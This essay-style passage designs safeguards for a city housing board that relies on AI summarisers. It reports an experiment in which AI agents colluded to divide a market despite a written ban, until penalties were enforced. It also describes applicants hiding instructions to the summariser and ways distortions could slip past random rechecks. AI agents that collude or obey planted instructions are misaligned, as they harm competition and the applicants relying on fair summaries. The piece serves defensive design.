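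An amendment rule for a system with AI components also has to cover new instructions to the AI and suppliers' updates. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", which would require a new legal process when an update in effect amends the rule that a system applies. Deciding what counts as material is hard, especially if it is up to the agency that wants to avoid the process. The housing board could test for changes by having every supplier summarise the same ten old applications each month, mixed in with new ones. If the summaries left out more than an agreed number of key facts, the city would treat the model as changed.

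Caputo would also have courts defer to agencies that audit their AI against set standards. That would give agencies a reason to audit, but it could recreate the conflict of interest in Gujarat's old system if agencies chose and paid their own auditors.

### Written bans and enforced penalties

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether AI agents obey a written rule when breaking it is profitable. Two agents ran rival companies that sold the same two products. In each round they chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they could see past prices and quantities. Earlier research had found that such agents learn to divide the market, with each company specialising in one product.

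The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements. The first had no rules against collusion. The second added a written ban to the agents' instructions. In the third, software monitored the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and finally suspensions.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
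| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The small difference between no rules and a written ban could easily be due to chance. With two copies of GPT-5 Mini, collusion was worse under the ban, with an average score of 3.60 compared with 2.93 with no rules. Enforcement lowered the score for all six combinations of models.

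Collusion is unprofitable if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, is at least as large as the gain. If collusion gains a company 100 and the software detects it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be at least 400.

The experiment is good evidence that a written ban may achieve very little, but weaker evidence of why enforcement worked. The software penalised specialisation and market concentration, and the same two measures determined the collusion score, so agents could have improved their score by avoiding those patterns without competing harder. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests more competition, but fines may explain part of the fall. The agents facing penalties also received a notice each round with their status and advice on recovering from a penalty, and these reminders may have caused some of the effect.

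Agents built on different companies' models colluded about as much as two copies of one model. Idowu and colleagues cite another study in which more varied agents colluded less, so whether mixing suppliers reduces collusion probably depends on the task.

The agents in the experiment were instructed to maximise profit, so a fine gave them a reason to change. The housing board's summariser earns nothing, so a penalty would have to fall on its supplier. But the written ban had only a weak effect in the experiment, which is a good reason not to rely on an instruction telling the summariser to be impartial.

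### Designs that remain proposals

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) divides power over a network of AI agents three ways. The agents write and vote on the rules for particular tasks, ordinary software carries those rules out, and humans judge disputes. The owner of an offending agent bears the penalty. Humans write the basic rules, which the agents can't change.

AgentCity has several protections against corrupt judges. There should be seven judges, and never fewer than five. No judge may be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row, or judge an agent they are linked to. Each judge puts down a deposit. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing a majority would cost 67% to 80% of the value at stake.

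That calculation holds only if bribed judges expect to lose their deposits. Taking a deposit requires two-thirds of the judges, or five out of seven, so three bribed judges could protect one another. Ruan and Zhang also mention a watchdog, which would need the power to act without the judges' consent.

The design's four "clerk" agents, which register members, run debates, brief the voters and turn their decisions into code, are another weak point. Ruan and Zhang treat the clerks as trustworthy and leave attacks on them for later work. Bagg expected powerful interests to target much the same jobs in a legislature chosen by lot.

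Ruan and Zhang had results only from small pilot studies when they described AgentCity. The planned main experiments, with 50 to 1,000 agents, use a program in place of human judges, so they can't show whether real judges would examine cases carefully or approve them by habit.

Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, lists four rules against capture for open networks of AI agents, as part of a larger scheme based on the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Some would suit the housing board better than others:

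| Rule | How it works | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic voting | Ten votes on one proposal cost 100 credits, and one vote costs 1 | Someone with ten fake identities can cast ten votes for 10 credits |
| Conviction voting | Support counts for more the longer a voter maintains it | Participation collapsed in one online community that used it |
| Time locks | A change takes effect only after a delay | Someone must be watching and able to object |
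| Exit rights | Dissenters can leave | Residents can't take their share of the housing budget with them |

Ruan presents these as design directions, not proven methods. The paper's evidence is a survey of OpenClaw, a large network of AI agents, which had only 12 of the 64 institutional features the theory calls for. This suggests that OpenClaw lacks safeguards, but not that the proposed ones would work. Ruan also warns that adding only some of them can make matters worse, for example if a network can expel members before it has anyone to hear their appeals.

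Idowu and colleagues likewise describe their mapping of human rules to AI agents as mainly conceptual. They cite experiments on a few of the mechanisms, but nobody has tested the full set together.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a way to state how much power an authority has actually handed over. Applied to the housing board, their levels would look like this:

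| Level | Who decides on grants |
|---|---|
| 0 | The city council alone |
| 1 | The council, after hearing the board's advice |
| 2 | The board, unless the council uses a veto or amendment process fixed in advance |
| 3 | The board, whose decision binds the council |
| 4 | As level 3, and every application goes to the board automatically |
| 5 | As level 4, and residents also control the rules for such boards |

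The imaginary board is at level 4 because the council can't withhold an application or overturn a grant but still makes the board's rules. The levels measure power, and a captured board would do more harm at level 4 than at level 1. Ovadya and colleagues therefore add a "system card" with questions on topics such as manipulation, outside scrutiny and whether the authority can legally bind itself. They warn against giving more power to a process that isn't ready for it. They classify some real cases, placing Meta's Oversight Board, for example, at level 4 for decisions on individual posts and level 1 for policy advice. They haven't tested whether institutions that use the framework make better decisions or resist capture.

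### A specification for the housing board

The city could write its main safeguards like this:

| Safeguard | Who acts, and when | Public record | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three suppliers | A public draw assigns each complete application to one of them | Numbered list of applications and the data behind each draw | Anyone can repeat the calculation |
| Control of instructions | A housing official and a state auditor must both approve any change, which takes effect 14 days later | Old and new wording, and who approved it | Both versions summarise the ten old applications |
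| Human recheck | After a summary arrives, a draw gives the case a 10% chance of a second summary, which a person writes from the full file before the vote | Both summaries, without private details | Staff plant omissions to see whether the person finds them |
| Suspensive veto | Any five board members can suspend a grant or a pending change once, for up to 30 days; a majority then decides | Written reasons and the final vote | A yearly count of suspensions that changed the result |
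| Paper fallback | The board's clerk must switch to human-written summaries if fewer than two suppliers are fit to use | Date and reason for each switch | One practice week a year |

A serious distortion would make a supplier unfit until the state auditor had investigated. A supplier's new model version would count as a change to the instructions and require the same approvals and delay.

Board members can use the veto to stop a suspicious change during the 14-day delay. There is no emergency procedure for changing the instructions faster. At Beanstalk, an emergency procedure let the attacker take the money quickly. If the summariser develops a fault, the board can use paper until the correction is ready.

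Suppose someone distorts 20 summaries, and a recheck always exposes a distortion. Each distorted summary has a 90% chance of not being rechecked, so the chance that all 20 go undetected is 0.9^20, or about 12%. For 40 distorted summaries, it is about 1.5%.

Real rechecks will be less reliable, because two honest people can disagree about which facts belong in a summary. If a recheck exposes a distortion only half the time, the chance that every distortion goes undetected rises to 36% for 20 distorted summaries and 13% for 40. A single distorted summary has at least a 90% chance of going undetected, however reliable the rechecks are. Random rechecks are therefore much better at catching persistent steering than a single favour. The city could catch more single favours by rechecking every application for an unusually large grant.

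*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) labels the main claims about a proposed design as guaranteed by its structure, argued, targeted or measured, and states that no figure in the book is measured. The same labels would be useful in documents like this one. In the housing specification, the 14-day delay could count as guaranteed if the software can't load new instructions any sooner. The 12% would not count as measured until the planted omissions had shown how often rechecks find a distortion.

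### How someone could still capture the board

The large landlord might first try to influence the board's members. If it influenced 30% of the pool, it would have a 5% chance of controlling a majority of the 15 seats and a 48% chance of controlling the five needed for a suspension. With those five seats, it could delay a rival's grant by 30 days, which would block the grant only if the money was no longer available afterwards. The landlord could also bribe members after the draw, so the city should keep their terms short and consider a secret ballot.

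Bribing an engineer at one supplier would give the landlord influence over about a third of the summaries. Any particular application would have a 30% chance (1/3 × 0.9) of going to the corrupt supplier and having its distortion escape a recheck. If the landlord wanted help with all 60 of its applications in a year, the corrupt supplier would handle about 20, and the chance that every distortion escapes would again be 12%. Having the other two suppliers check each summary for missing facts would often expose one corrupt supplier, but not an error that all three shared.

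An applicant can hide instructions to the summariser in an application without bribing anyone. The draw offers little protection if the trick works on all three models. Software that keeps only the text a human reader can see would stop invisible instructions, but not a visible misleading argument. The random recheck is a weak deterrent for someone who applies only once. With a 10% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to be ten times the gain to deter them, and a city can hardly fine a homeowner $200,000 over a $20,000 grant. The threat of exclusion from future grants should work better on the landlord, which applies 60 times a year.

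A simple addition would be to send each applicant the summary of their case and give them five days to correct mistakes. Applicants know their cases well and would catch many omissions that hurt them, but they wouldn't report errors that made their case look better than it was.

Accurate summaries of a misleading file would pass every check in the table. If the landlord persuaded a building inspector to exaggerate the damage to its properties, the AI and the human rechecker would both repeat the inspector's figures. Only a second inspection could expose this, and the specification doesn't include one.

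Housing officials also receive the applications before any draw. They could lose a rival's file or keep declaring it incomplete, as customs staff in Madagascar kept declarations out of the random assignment. The city should give every applicant a numbered receipt on the first day and publish the full list, including applications it rejected as incomplete. The list would still omit people whom officials discouraged from applying.

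A change to the instructions could favour the landlord without looking suspicious. For example, telling the summariser to put "evidence of ability to complete the work" first sounds reasonable, but it would help large companies with professional paperwork. Both approvers might accept it in good faith, and 14 days' notice is useless if nobody reads it. Testing the new wording on old applications might reveal the effect if they include some from small applicants and someone compares how those applicants fare.

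The mayor is a weakness shared by this city's safeguards, because the mayor appoints the housing official who approves changes, and that official's department receives the applications, manages the suppliers' contracts and employs the people who do the rechecks. The state auditor is the only outsider with a regular role. Moving the rechecks to the auditor's office would separate them from the department, but it would also make the auditor a more valuable target for capture.

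The landlord might prefer the fallback. If it could make two suppliers unavailable, the department's own staff would write every summary until the suppliers returned. The paper process therefore needs protection too. A draw should decide which employee summarises each case, and the 10% recheck should continue.

The board also needs protection from the city council, which could abolish the draw or the rechecks unless the city charter made that harder. Even then, a captured council could underfund the rechecks without changing the specification.

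Finally, a winning vote doesn't ensure that the right person gets the money. The finance office should publish each payment beside the board's decision, so that residents can spot a grant that went unpaid or went to someone else. Before the board starts work, the city could stress-test the board's rules against all these attacks, as ICANN's working group did with its own rules.

### What the safeguards cost

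If a person needs four hours to summarise an application, 600 applications would take 2,400 hours a year without AI. Rechecking 10% would take 240 hours. Checking three suppliers' summaries of ten old applications every month would add 90 hours, at 15 minutes per summary. Both checks together would take 330 hours, so the city would still save most of the work, before counting the suppliers' fees, the state auditor's time and the second inspections that the specification lacks.

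The 14-day delay also creates work, because about 23 applications arrive in that time and handling them on paper while a correction waits would take around 92 hours. If the suppliers release new versions every month, the approvers will be busy and may start approving updates by habit. The city could require suppliers to keep each version available for a year, though it would then be using older and perhaps less accurate models.

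Raising the recheck rate from 10% to 25% would take 360 more hours a year. If rechecks always exposed distortions, this would cut the chance that 20 distortions all go undetected from 12% to 0.3%. But there would still be a 75% chance that a single distorted summary would not be rechecked. The city might do better to spend some of those hours inspecting buildings, since no number of rechecks would expose a false inspection report.
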